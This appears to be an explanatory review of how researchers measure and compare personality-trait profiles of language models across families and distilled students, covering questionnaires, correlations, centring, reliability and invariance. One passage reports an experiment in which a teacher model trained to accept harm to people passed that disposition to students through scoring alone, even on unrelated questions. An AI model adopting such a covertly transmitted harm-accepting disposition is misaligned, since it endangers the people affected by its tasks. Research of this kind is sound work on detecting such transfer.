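# Personality-trait measurements of language models across model families and distilled students

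## What it means to measure a model's personality and compare it with another's

Researchers measure a language model's personality by giving it a psychological questionnaire or rating its behavior, then scoring it on traits such as agreeableness or caution. A model's scores on a set of traits make up its trait profile. Researchers compare the profiles of models from different developers, of different versions of a model, and of a model and the models derived from it.

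In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, on answers written by a larger model, the teacher. Suppose a student trained on fifty thousand such answers takes the same fifty-item personality test as its teacher, and both score as very agreeable, very conscientious and hardly neurotic. The student may have acquired these traits from the teacher. It may also have scored that way before distillation, because both models learned from much the same web text and both developers wanted a polite assistant. Or nearly any assistant may give flattering answers on the test. Distinguishing these explanations first requires knowing what a trait score is and how two models can be related.

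### Traits and how a questionnaire scores them

In psychology, a trait is an enduring tendency, such as shyness, while a state is temporary. When describing language models, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use such terms for systematic patterns in a model's responses and make no claim about any experience behind them, as they explain in their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*.

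The usual set of traits is the Big Five, which psychologists identified using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding descriptions that correlate across people. Openness is intellectual curiosity and interest in new experiences. Conscientiousness covers orderliness, self-discipline and dependability. Extraversion is how talkative, assertive and energetic someone is, and agreeableness is how good-natured and cooperative they are. Neuroticism is proneness to unpleasant emotions such as anxiety and anger. Some questionnaires score its opposite, emotional stability, so anyone comparing results across tests has to check which of the two each test scores.

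A widely used questionnaire comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of test items. It has ten statements per trait, and the respondent rates each from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). "Am the life of the party" is a forward-keyed item for extraversion, which means that agreement counts towards the trait and a rating of 4 adds four points. Agreement with a reverse-keyed item, such as "Don't talk a lot", counts against the trait, so the scorer reverses the scale and a rating of 2 adds four points. The ten values sum to a score between 10 and 50.

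Reverse-keyed items offer some protection against a respondent who agrees with everything, but only on scales with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. In this questionnaire, only the extraversion scale meets that condition. A model that answered "very accurate" to all fifty items would score 30 on extraversion, which is the midpoint, but 34 on agreeableness, 34 on conscientiousness and 38 on intellect (the IPIP's version of openness). It would score 18 on emotional stability, because eight of those ten items are reverse-keyed. A pure response bias (a tendency to pick one end of the scale regardless of the item's content) therefore produces an uneven profile that looks like a personality, and two models with the same bias would share it.

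To test a model, researchers turn each questionnaire item into a prompt. For instance, the testing framework *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) takes the 44-item Big Five Inventory, with statements such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", and instructs the model to return the number of its answer. Some researchers record that number, while others look at the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers before it writes one. Ye and colleagues cite work on language tests in which these two methods gave inconsistent results.

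### Self-description, behaviour and internal activity

A questionnaire collects a model's statements about itself, but the evidence so far suggests that these match its behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about chatbot behaviours, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave them thirty times to models from 17 developers. In addition, 151 people and a group of LLM judges (language models that rate other models' responses) rated 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended behaviour. People and judges agreed moderately, with an average correlation of .51. The models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only .09, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Verbosity was a partial exception, at .40.

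A model's questionnaire answers can differ sharply from its behavior. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models endorsed the view that one should think before acting, but often recommended impulsive actions. So a student may match its teacher in questionnaire answers or in behavior without matching it in both.

Rating a model's behaviour gets closer to what users encounter than asking the model to describe itself, but raters make errors. Counting trait-related words with a dictionary misses nuance. LLM judges are inexpensive, but they may share tendencies with the models they rate. For responsiveness, one of Contreras's traits, the models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the LLM judges' ratings and at .18 with people's ratings. Agreement between a model's self-description and an LLM judge's rating is therefore weak evidence that either matches human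 judgment.

A third kind of measurement uses the model's activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text, rather than its self-description. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had the open model Llama 3.3 70B fill in the 50-item questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano. This gave each character five trait scores and a description in its own voice. They then prompted the model with each description plus an ordinary question and recorded the activations. For each trait and each layer, they used linear regression to find a direction *w* and a constant *b* such that the trait score *s* is roughly *w*·*a* + *b*, where *a* is the activation. The formula can then estimate the trait from a new activation.

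These estimates cleanly separated adjectives from the high and low ends of each trait, though the regression had never used those adjectives. Pushing the activations along a direction also shifted the model's choices among fixed statements, but it had limited influence on open-ended writing. Because the regression used scores from role-play, the method detects how this model represents the character a text calls for, rather than the model's default manner. A direction from Llama also can't be interpreted directly in another network, because the other network's internal coordinates are different.

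Comparing models therefore requires a common scale. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) offers a possible one. It reports that the trait axes inside one small model, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, have much the same arrangement as one built from millions of human ratings. Projecting a model's text onto those axes would allow a comparison between the personality it expresses and a human reference, without relying on the model's self-report.

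### How models come to be related

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, producing a base model. In post-training, developers use example answers and human feedback on the model's outputs to turn the base model into an assistant.

Two models can share something from either phase of training. If several teams fine-tune the same base model, training it further on their own smaller datasets, the resulting models all start from identical weights. A developer may also train a new generation from scratch and reuse only the data or the post-training aims. Models related in either way can carry the same family name, so readers cannot tell from the name alone which relation applies.

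A distilled student need not share any weights with its teacher. In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to reproduce them token by token, so any model whose text can be collected can serve as the teacher. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) was an early test of which other properties the student picks up from that text. LLaMa2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B each answered some 52,000 general prompts, and three student models trained on the answers. The researchers then looked for changes in toxicity, social bias, calibration and textual characteristics, which form a rough profile but do not measure the Big Five traits. In two of the six pairings, a model trained on its own answers, which makes those pairings a useful comparison because another model's character cannot explain any change in them.

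Text records only the tokens the teacher produced. A developer with access to the teacher's internals can train the student on the probabilities the teacher assigned to every candidate token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a generated answer is one example, while a full distribution also scores the alternatives. For example, after writing "I would", the teacher might give "suggest" 50%, "advise" 40% and "insist on" almost nothing. The text contains only one of these options, but the probabilities also show that "advise" was nearly as likely as "suggest" and that "insist on" was very unlikely. Such preferences are arguably what make up a model's manner. The standard version of this method requires the teacher and student to share a token vocabulary, which makes it awkward to use across model families.

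In on-policy distillation, the student trains on answers it writes itself, and the teacher scores them. At each point in an answer, the student gives token *v* probability *p*(*v*), and the teacher gives it probability *q*(*v*). Training reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens of *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when the student favours tokens to which the teacher gives little probability. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common implementation computes the logarithm only for the token the student wrote, which equals the full sum on average. The student's text determines where the teacher's correction applies, as *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, and the teacher supplies the target at each of those points.

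A teacher model can pass on a disposition by scoring a student's answers, even if the student never sees anything the teacher wrote. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of harm to people when that served its task, and another copy to avoid such harm. Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-4.1-8B, wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions, and one of the two teachers scored them. In later tests that set a business goal against a stated risk to people, the Granite student avoided the harmful option 33.4% of the time if the harm-accepting teacher had scored its answers and 42.5% if the harm-avoiding teacher had. For the Qwen student, the figures were 28.4% and 35.8%. These differences came from the scores alone, even though the knowledge questions had nothing to do with safety.

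A distilled student was already a model before distillation, so both its starting weights and its teacher shape its personality. In their main experiment, Tang and Yen trained students from three different base models on the same teachers' written answers. After training on the harm-avoiding Qwen teacher's answers, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases and a Granite student in 51.5%. The student's base model mattered more with a second pair of teachers, built from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Ministral-8B, from the same developer as those teachers, was more harm-avoiding after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher than from the other, as expected, while Granite came out nearly the same with either teacher. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause.

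A student's score is best read as its score before distillation plus a shift, and only the shift can come from the teacher. The student may already have scored close to the teacher before distillation. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B, for example, come from the same developer, so a similarity between them could easily predate any distillation. Someone who measures only the teacher and the finished student cannot separate the shift from the student's original score.

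### Four senses of "stable"

It helps to know that two profiles are each stable before comparing them. Stability can mean several things, the least demanding being that the model gets the same score when it is asked the same questions again. A model that always outputs its most probable token should pass this check automatically, so the check is informative only when the model samples its answers with some randomness.

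A harder requirement is that the score stay stable when the questionnaire is reworded. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) repeatedly gave the DeepSeek model a Big Five questionnaire and three variants of it. Mean agreeableness was 57.9 on the original and between 58.3 and 59.1 on the variants. Mean openness was 51.5 on the original but 57.0 on the third variant, a gap nearly three times the standard deviation of the original scores. The study calls the results generally consistent, which is fair for agreeableness but overstates the consistency of the openness scores.

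According to the IPIP's guidance, the order of items and the number of response options generally make little difference when people take a test. For models, Ye and colleagues report that small changes in wording or in the order of the options can shift answers systematically. They also find that models often do well on internal consistency, meaning that their answers to the items of one scale agree with each other, but badly when given a parallel form of the test.

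Stability can also mean that models keep their ranking, so that a model more agreeable than another on one test or in one context is also more agreeable in the next. The ranking can hold perfectly even if every score changes, provided they all move together. *Stick to your role!*, a study of the values that language models express, illustrates this kind of stability with a question about people: "Does Jack always value Tradition more than Jane does?" Psychologists usually answer it by correlating people's scores at two dates, but the study uses different contexts instead of dates.

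The last sense concerns the relations among traits. Conscientious people tend to be somewhat less neurotic, for example, and the question is whether that pattern of correlations recurs in another group or at another time. Ibáñez, Viruela and colleagues (2016), in *An Investigation of Five Types of Personality Trait Continuity*, tested 234 Spanish adolescents at 12 and again at 15, and found more stability in some senses than in others. Average conscientiousness fell sharply, from 82.1 to 70.5. The adolescents' ranking held only moderately, with correlations between .42 and .50 depending on the trait. The relations among traits hardly changed, with congruence coefficients, which measure how alike two factors are, between .85 and .94 (1 means that their loadings are proportional). Personality isn't constant in adults either. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less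 stable than people think*, followed almost 167,000 people in eight long-running surveys and found that average Big Five scores change over a lifetime about as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more.

With only one teacher and one student, researchers can directly check only whether scores stay stable when the test is repeated or reworded. Checking rankings and relations among traits requires a group of models. Some researchers make a group out of a single model by prompting it to play many different people, which Ye and colleagues call treating the model as a population. The resulting relations among traits describe the characters one model can play, and they need not hold across different models. A single pair does provide two profiles, and the obvious way to compare them is to correlate them.

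## What a correlation between models does and does not show

The scores from a study of several models fit into a table with one row per model and one column per trait. Correlating two rows gives a profile correlation, which shows whether the two models tend to score high on the same traits. Correlating two columns gives a trait correlation, which shows whether the models that score high on agreeableness, for example, also tend to score high on conscientiousness. A researcher needs a profile correlation to find out whether a student resembles its teacher, because a trait correlation describes the whole group of models and does not show whether any two of them are alike.

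With many teachers and students, a researcher can also correlate the teachers' scores on a single trait with their students' scores. Psychologists do the same with people's self-ratings and ratings by a friend or relative, and call the result trait agreement. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) analyzed such pairs of ratings on 30 narrow traits for 4,115 people in four European samples. They showed that average trait agreement equals the average profile correlation once every trait and every profile is rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Without that rescaling, profile correlations are often slightly higher because they also reflect what most people have in common, and this common part is very large for language models.

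### Why unrelated models have similar profiles

Here are invented scores for two models, A and B, on a scale from 1 to 5, with the average for the group of models they belong to.

| Trait | Group average | Model A | Model B | A minus average | B minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Extraversion | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
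| Agreeableness | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.6 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Neuroticism | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The raw profile correlation between A and B is about 0.97. The calculation subtracts each model's mean (3.72 for A and 3.60 for B) from its scores, multiplies the results trait by trait, and adds up the products, which gives 4.98. It then divides 4.98 by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 4.588 and 5.740. Neuroticism contributes 3.46 of the 4.98, so most of the apparent resemblance comes from both models scoring low on neuroticism, as the whole group does.

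The last two columns hold the centred profiles, which are the scores minus the group average. Their correlation is exactly −1 because wherever A is above average, B is below it by the same amount.

Both correlations are correct. A and B never differ by more than 0.4 points, and a user might not be able to tell them apart. The raw correlation mostly reflects that both are typical assistants, while the centred one compares how each differs from the other models. The centred correlation is the relevant one for judging whether one model descends from the other, because two typical assistants will share typical traits whether or not they are related.

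To estimate the raw correlation between unrelated models, suppose each model's scores are the group average plus random departures. If *s*² is the variance of the average profile across traits and *d*² is the variance of the departures, the expected correlation is roughly *s*²/(*s*² + *d*²). In the example, *s*² is about 1.27. If models typically depart from the average by 0.3 points, *d*² is 0.09 and two models with nothing else in common will correlate at about 0.93. With departures of 0.5 points, the correlation is still about 0.84. Most assistants score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, so one should expect a raw correlation above roughly 0.9 between any two of them.

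The raw correlation also depends on an arbitrary choice of which end of a trait to score. If emotional stability is scored instead of neuroticism, A gets 4.1 and B gets 4.3, and their correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.85, although neither model has changed.

Psychologists have long dealt with this problem by separating the normative part of a profile, which is the average, from the distinctive part, which is the person's departure from it. *A Framework for Profile Similarity* (Furr, 2008) sets out how to analyse both parts along with overall similarity. *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families* points out that fathers and sons tend to have similar vocational interests partly because men in general score higher on certain interests, so even a man and a boy paired at random should show some similarity. If a teacher and a student model are both assistants, their profiles should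 likewise show some similarity for that reason alone.

Studies of language models don't always make this distinction. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave 12 models a personality questionnaire of the kind that technology companies use in hiring, with answers from 1 to 9. For most pairs of models, the correlation between their answers across the questions exceeded 0.7, and Fu and Shi concluded that the models have almost the same personality profile. They did not centre the answers, and they ran each model only once. Most models' answers correlated between 0.3 and 0.5 with the company's reference answers, so the models appear to share something that the reference answers lack. But the high correlations between models can't show which models are especially close to each other, or why.

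### Choosing the average, and counting the traits

Centring requires a reference group, and the result depends on which one the researcher picks. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study of couples, subtracts separate averages for men and women because their typical profiles can differ. For models, separate averages might make sense for small and large models, or for base models and assistants. But if most of the reference group comes from the teacher's family, the average includes whatever that family has in common, and subtracting it hides a student's resemblance to the family.

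A small reference group also biases the correlation. If the group consists only of the two models, their centred profiles are always exact opposites, and the correlation is −1 whatever the scores. (The example with A and B is equally extreme because their average happens to equal the group average.) With *N* unrelated models of similar variability, centring on their own average gives a typical correlation of about −1/(*N* − 1), or −0.09 for twelve models. Leaving the two models out of the average biases the correlation upward, to about +0.09 with ten other models, because both centred profiles then contain the same error in the average. It is therefore better to compare a teacher and student's correlation with those of unrelated pairs centred in the same way than with zero.

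A larger difficulty is that five traits provide only five data points. If the departures are independent and normally distributed, about one unrelated pair in five will have a centred correlation above 0.5. A correlation must reach about 0.88, in either direction, to be significant at the 5% level. With 30 narrow traits the threshold drops to about 0.36, but narrow traits within the same broad trait overlap, so they provide less information than 30 independent traits would. Testing more pairs also helps. Allik and colleagues cite a calculation that 30 traits measured in 11 people give as much statistical power as a correlation between two traits in 300 people.

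A correlation compares the shapes of two profiles and ignores their level and spread. A student that scores half a point below its teacher on every trait still has a raw correlation of 1 with it, as does a student whose peaks and troughs are half as large as the teacher's. An assessment of how strongly a trait has carried over should therefore also include the differences in points.

### How unreliable scores limit a correlation

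The departures in the example are only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so a little measurement error could easily produce them. Random error in scores pulls correlations towards zero, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. If two measures have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, where reliability is the share of the variance in the scores that is not random error, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂).

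Dividing the observed correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities estimates what the correlation would be if both measures were free of error. This is called the correction for attenuation. Because a true correlation can't exceed 1, that square root is also the highest correlation a study can expect to observe.

Contreras applied this correction to the comparison between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of their behaviour. To estimate the ratings' reliability, Contreras repeatedly split each model's ratings into two random halves and checked how well the halves agreed about the models. Reliability ranged from .31 to .62 depending on the trait, which alone caps the observable correlation at between .55 and .78. For verbosity, correction raises the correlation from .40 to .71. For the other four traits, it remains between −.18 and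 +.26, so unreliable ratings do not explain why self-description and behaviour fail to match on those traits. Guardedness is the clearest case, because it had the most reliable ratings and its observed correlation was still −.14.

The correction does not make an estimate more certain. The confidence interval around the observed correlation of .40 for verbosity runs from −.18 to .70, and the correction divides both the estimate and the ends of the interval by a number below 1, which widens the interval.

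A comparison of centred profiles depends on how reliably each model's departures from the average are measured, and these can be unreliable even when the raw profile looks very reliable. Suppose true departures have a standard deviation of 0.15 points, about the size of A's, and measurement error has the same standard deviation. Two raw profiles of the same model would then correlate at about 0.98, because both contain the large differences between traits that all assistants share. But half the variance in the centred scores would be error, so their reliability would be 0.5. Even if a student had copied its teacher's personality perfectly, the expected correlation between their centred profiles would be only about 0.5, a value that one in five unrelated pairs exceeds by chance. More runs can reduce the random error, so one run per model is a weak basis for centred comparisons.

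The correction for attenuation adjusts only for random error, so it won't reveal a response bias that two models share. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) shows that response bias can make scores look reliable, so such a bias can also distort the correction.

### Comparing factors with the congruence coefficient

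So far the comparison has been between two models' scores. A researcher may instead want to know whether traits are organised in the same way in two groups of models. Factor analysis describes that organisation with loadings, which indicate how strongly each item reflects an underlying factor. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings *x*₁, *x*₂, … from one group with the loadings *y*₁, *y*₂, … from the other:

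φ = Σ*x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / √(Σ*x*ᵢ² × Σ*y*ᵢ²).

Tucker's congruence coefficient is a correlation calculated without subtracting the means. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually treat two factors as equivalent at .95 or above and as fairly similar from .85 to .94.

The congruence coefficient can differ greatly from the ordinary correlation because it doesn't subtract the mean from each set of loadings. Suppose four items load .7, .8, .7 and .8 on a factor in one group and .8, .7, .8 and .7 in the other. The correlation between the two sets is −1, but the congruence coefficient is .99. The congruence coefficient is more sensible here because a loading of zero means that an item is unrelated to the factor, and all four items are clearly related to it in both groups.

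Questionnaire scores have no such natural zero, since a scale from 1 to 5 doesn't include zero. Applied to the raw scores of A and B, the formula gives .997, which is even less informative than the raw correlation. The formula suits centred scores better because their zero is meaningful: it is the group average. With centred scores, the formula also gives the same result whether a questionnaire scores neuroticism or emotional stability.

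A congruence coefficient can be high even when the two groups' loadings are unrelated. If all the loadings in both groups are random numbers between .4 and .8, the coefficient will be about .96, because the loadings are all positive and of moderate size. The comparison is more demanding when it includes items that belong to other factors, because the near-zero loadings then have to match too.

Contreras ran one factor analysis on the first fifteen runs of every model and another on the last fifteen, and the five factors matched with coefficients between .957 and .976. This is good evidence that the factors are stable when the same 25 models retake the test, but it can't show that the same factors would appear in 25 other models.

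### Whether a score means the same thing in two models

Both kinds of comparison can be misleading if the test works differently in different models. Psychologists call the requirement that it work in the same way measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) explain it in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, using a simple model of how a trait produces an answer:

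*X*ᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ.

Here *X*ᵢ is the answer to item *i*, ξ is the respondent's true level of the trait, λᵢ is the item's loading, αᵢ is its intercept (a fixed amount added to the answer) and εᵢ is random noise. A test is invariant if respondents with the same ξ have the same distribution of answers regardless of group. In symbols, *F*(*X* | ξ, *g*) = *F*(*X* | ξ), where *F* is the distribution of answers and *g* is the group.

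Researchers usually test for measurement invariance in steps. *Do Cross-Group Differences in Life Satisfaction Reflect Measurement Bias or True Differences* describes these steps for groups of people. Configural invariance requires that the same items measure the trait in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings across groups, and scalar invariance adds equal intercepts. A higher average score in one group indicates a higher level of the trait only if scalar invariance holds.

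A questionnaire might measure caution with the item "I check my facts before I answer". If one developer has trained its models to describe themselves as careful, and this adds 0.8 points to their answers, they will score 0.8 points higher on the item than equally cautious models from other developers. Centring does not remove the difference, because not all models have the extra points. Two models from this developer would therefore both appear unusually cautious. If many items had such offsets, the two models' centred profiles would correlate even if their actual traits had nothing in common. The correlation would reflect a shared way of answering questionnaires, which one model may have got from the other, rather than the traits the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

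Sühr and colleagues argue that invariance cannot be assumed even among language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees and on different data. Their argument is about benchmarks, but it applies at least as well to questionnaires. They also point out that people's average Big Five scores in one reference sample fell between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced scale scores 3, so its result looks like a typical human score.

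Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), introducing a collection of papers called *Measurement Invariance*, report that strict forms of invariance seldom hold in studies of people and that researchers often compare groups anyway. In one of the papers, soldiers answered questions about post-traumatic stress before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq. The relation between symptoms and answers had changed so much that the researchers recommended treating the two scores as measures of different things. Distillation may similarly change how a student model uses a rating scale, since the student is trained on the teacher's answers. Its score could then shift without a change in the trait.

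Van de Schoot and colleagues describe a less strict alternative, approximate invariance, which allows differences in loadings and intercepts if they are small enough for a fair comparison. But all of these tests require a group of respondents on each side, and one teacher and one student are only one respondent each. Having people rate both models' behaviour, without knowing which model wrote what, avoids errors caused by differences in how the models use a rating scale.

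### Why models are not independent respondents

In the late 1880s the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage and descent customs in about 350 societies, and treated the associations he found as evidence of how institutions develop. Francis Galton objected that many of these societies might have borrowed their customs from each other or inherited them from a common ancestor, so they did not count as independent evidence. This became known as Galton's problem. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes how anthropologists, biologists and linguists all ran into it and first tried to solve it by selecting unrelated cases.

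Treating related nations as independent can produce many false positives. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which two variables had no causal connection. An ordinary regression should give a false positive in about 5% of such datasets. The rate was 36% when both variables strongly followed shared cultural ancestry, and as high as 77% when both strongly followed geography. They also reanalysed twelve published correlations between nations, and after they controlled for both kinds of relatedness, half were compatible with no association.

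Language models are, if anything, more closely related to each other than nations are. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them built on very few pretrained ones. If a hundred fine-tuned versions of one Llama model are all agreeable and verbose, that is closer to one observation of the two traits occurring together than to a hundred.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose *n* models come in families of *m*, and the scores of two models from the same family correlate at *r* across families. For estimating an average score, the models are worth only

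*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For example, 56 models in families of 4 with *r* = 0.6 count as 56/2.8, or about 20. If family members were no more alike than strangers, all 56 would count, and if they were identical, only the 14 families would.

For a correlation between two traits, the reduction in effective sample size depends on the within-family correlations of both. If both traits have a within-family correlation of 0.6, the *r* in the formula is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the 56 models count as about 27 independent ones. The correlation needed for statistical significance then rises from about .26 to about .38. If either trait has no within-family correlation, the effective sample size stays at 56.

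Repeated runs of a single model are an extreme case because they are nearly copies of each other. Contreras's first factor analysis used fifteen runs of each of 25 models, or 375 rows of data, and weighted each row by 1/15 so that every model counted once. Contreras also repeated the analysis, leaving out one developer's models each time. Most of the five factors barely changed, but the verbosity factor depended largely on OpenAI's four models, and its congruence with the original fell to .611 without them.

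Grouping models by developer only partly solves the problem, because developers use much of the same web text and sometimes train on the outputs of each other's models. In Claessens and colleagues' simulations, when geography had a strong influence, more than half of the results were still false positives after labels for language families were added. Statistical models that included a measure of how close each pair of nations is did better. It may be possible to use distances between language models in a similar way. *LLM DNA* (2025) computes such distances from representations of how models function, and uses them to build a tree that generally recovers known lineages, such as that from Llama 2 to Llama 3. However, these distances may reflect similarities in personality, so controlling for them could remove part of what a researcher wants to explain.

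For someone studying whether traits pass from one model to another, the within-family correlation is a finding in its own right. The 56 models form 1,540 pairs, 84 of them within families, but each model appears in 55 pairs, so treating the pairs as independent would overstate the evidence. A fairer test shuffles the family labels among the models many times and recalculates the average centred correlation within families after each shuffle. If the real labels give a higher average than nearly all of the shuffled ones, family members are more alike than chance would explain. The test can't show whether the similarity comes from shared weights, shared data or shared training aims.

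## Questionnaires given to many models

Several large questionnaire studies conclude that models have stable profiles, but a 2026 study of 56 models attributes most of the differences between models to how they use the rating scale.

### Scores that repeat

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) tested 18 models on two Big Five questionnaires, the 300-item IPIP-NEO and the 44-item Big Five Inventory. The models came from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Each prompt gave the model a short biography, such as that of someone who likes to remodel homes, and asked it to answer as that person. The researchers combined 50 biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the response options, so every model answered each item 1,250 times. They recorded the model's most probable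 option as its answer.

They then checked whether a model's answers to items about the same trait rose and fell together across the 1,250 prompts. The usual measure of this is Cronbach's alpha,

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. Flan-PaLM 62B, a version of Google's PaLM that had learned to follow instructions, had reliabilities in the mid to high .90s. For the base model of the same size, alpha ranged from −.55 to .67 depending on the trait. A long questionnaire makes a high alpha easier to reach: with 60 items per trait, an average correlation of only .20 gives an alpha of .94. The agreement between the two questionnaires is stronger evidence. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, scores for the same trait on the two tests correlated at .90 on average. The figure was .59 for Llama 2-Chat 7B, .28 for Mistral 7B Instruct,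 and close to zero for every base model.

So a large instruction-tuned model can keep up a coherent character when the prompt supplies one. These correlations don't show whether models have different characters by default, because each one compares a single model's answers under different biographies. A teacher and a student could both have an alpha of .95 and still have completely different default characters.

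In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured default profiles by giving the NEO Five-Factor Inventory five times each to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, and to two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, which wrap a model in additional instructions and code. They asked each item separately and shuffled the response options so that a preference for the first option would not favour one end of the scale. Scores hardly varied between repetitions, and neuroticism was consistently low.

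The agent systems' results suggest that a personality profile is an unreliable guide to a model's descent. Both systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they shared its weights. Yet AutoGen scored roughly 46 to 50 out of 60 on openness and conscientiousness, much like Gemini and Claude, while GPT-4o-mini on its own scored lower overall, with 44.7 on conscientiousness. The instructions around a model can evidently make its profile more like a competitor's than like the profile it has without them.

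Describing a situation moves the scores further. When the prompt described a divorce, GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism rose by 11.6 points and its extraversion fell by 10.3. The stable baseline therefore applies only to neutral prompts.

Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these studies, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, giving 22 models 11 psychological inventories in Russian. They ran each inventory three times at each of several temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Scores on two general personality tests, the BFI-2 (a revised Big Five Inventory) and the 16PF, hardly changed. Scores for symptoms of depression and anxiety changed most. The researchers point out that people's symptoms also fluctuate more than their personality traits.

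The choice of statistic may exaggerate this contrast. Fedorinina and colleagues measured stability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A standard deviation of 2 points is 50% of a mean of 4 but about 3% of a mean of 70, so a scale on which models report few symptoms will look unstable even if its scores move very little. The researchers acknowledge that low means inflate some of the largest values, but they also found values above 200% on scales with higher means, so some of the instability is probably real.

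Their results also show why profiles need centring. GPT-5.2, its chat version, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had nearly identical 16PF profiles, with high scores for intelligence, self-sufficiency and sensitivity. These were also the three highest traits on average across all 22 models. The OpenAI models may still be unusually alike, but checking this would require subtracting the average from each profile.

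The same problem affects a smaller experiment in the study. Fifteen volunteers filled in the inventories and had the chatbot they normally use do the same. For each volunteer, the correlation between their scores and their chatbot's across 40 scales was between .44 and .88, which Fedorinina and colleagues interpret as partial alignment with users. They did not report how well volunteers' scores correlated with those of other volunteers' chatbots, so it is unclear whether the volunteers were more similar to their own chatbots than to other people's.

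A model can repeat its answers consistently and still contradict itself. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) compares answers to personality items that appear twice in a questionnaire. People gave the same answer both times in about 73% of cases, Gemma in 99% and Qwen in 54%. A model called Scout repeated its answers more often than people did, but it also agreed more often with statements that contradict each other. Not all studies find that models' scores are stable. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* concludes that they are volatile on retesting and less stable than people's.

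### Why neuroticism comes out low in one study and high in another

Yu and colleagues report consistently low neuroticism, while Fedorinina and colleagues report high neuroticism in almost all of their models. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as low. The models in Yu and colleagues' study scored between 28 and about 33 on a scale from 12 to 60, only a little below the neutral midpoint of 36. GPT-4o-mini scored 13.5 when the researchers instructed it to have low neuroticism and 34.0 when they instructed it to have medium neuroticism, so by that standard the models' default scores are moderate.

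The tests also differ. The high scores come from the Eysenck Personality Inventory, which allows only yes-or-no answers. Its standard scoring key counts a "yes" towards neuroticism on all 24 neuroticism items, so any model that leans towards "yes" will score as neurotic. That leaning can't be the whole explanation, because 18 of the 22 models also had elevated scores on the inventory's lie scale, where most items count a "no". The lie scale is meant to detect people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous.

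The role in the prompt may matter as well. Fedorinina and colleagues told the models "You are a human" and asked for the first answer that came to mind, whereas Yu and colleagues specified no personality in their baseline condition. In *Personality at Scale*, Tosato, Lemay and colleagues gave the Big Five Inventory to Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of various sizes and had them answer as an assistant, a teacher, a Buddhist monk or a person with a mental disorder. Models answering as a person with depression or anxiety scored high on neuroticism. Differences in trait profile between roles accounted for 26% of the variance in scores, compared with 3% for those between model families.

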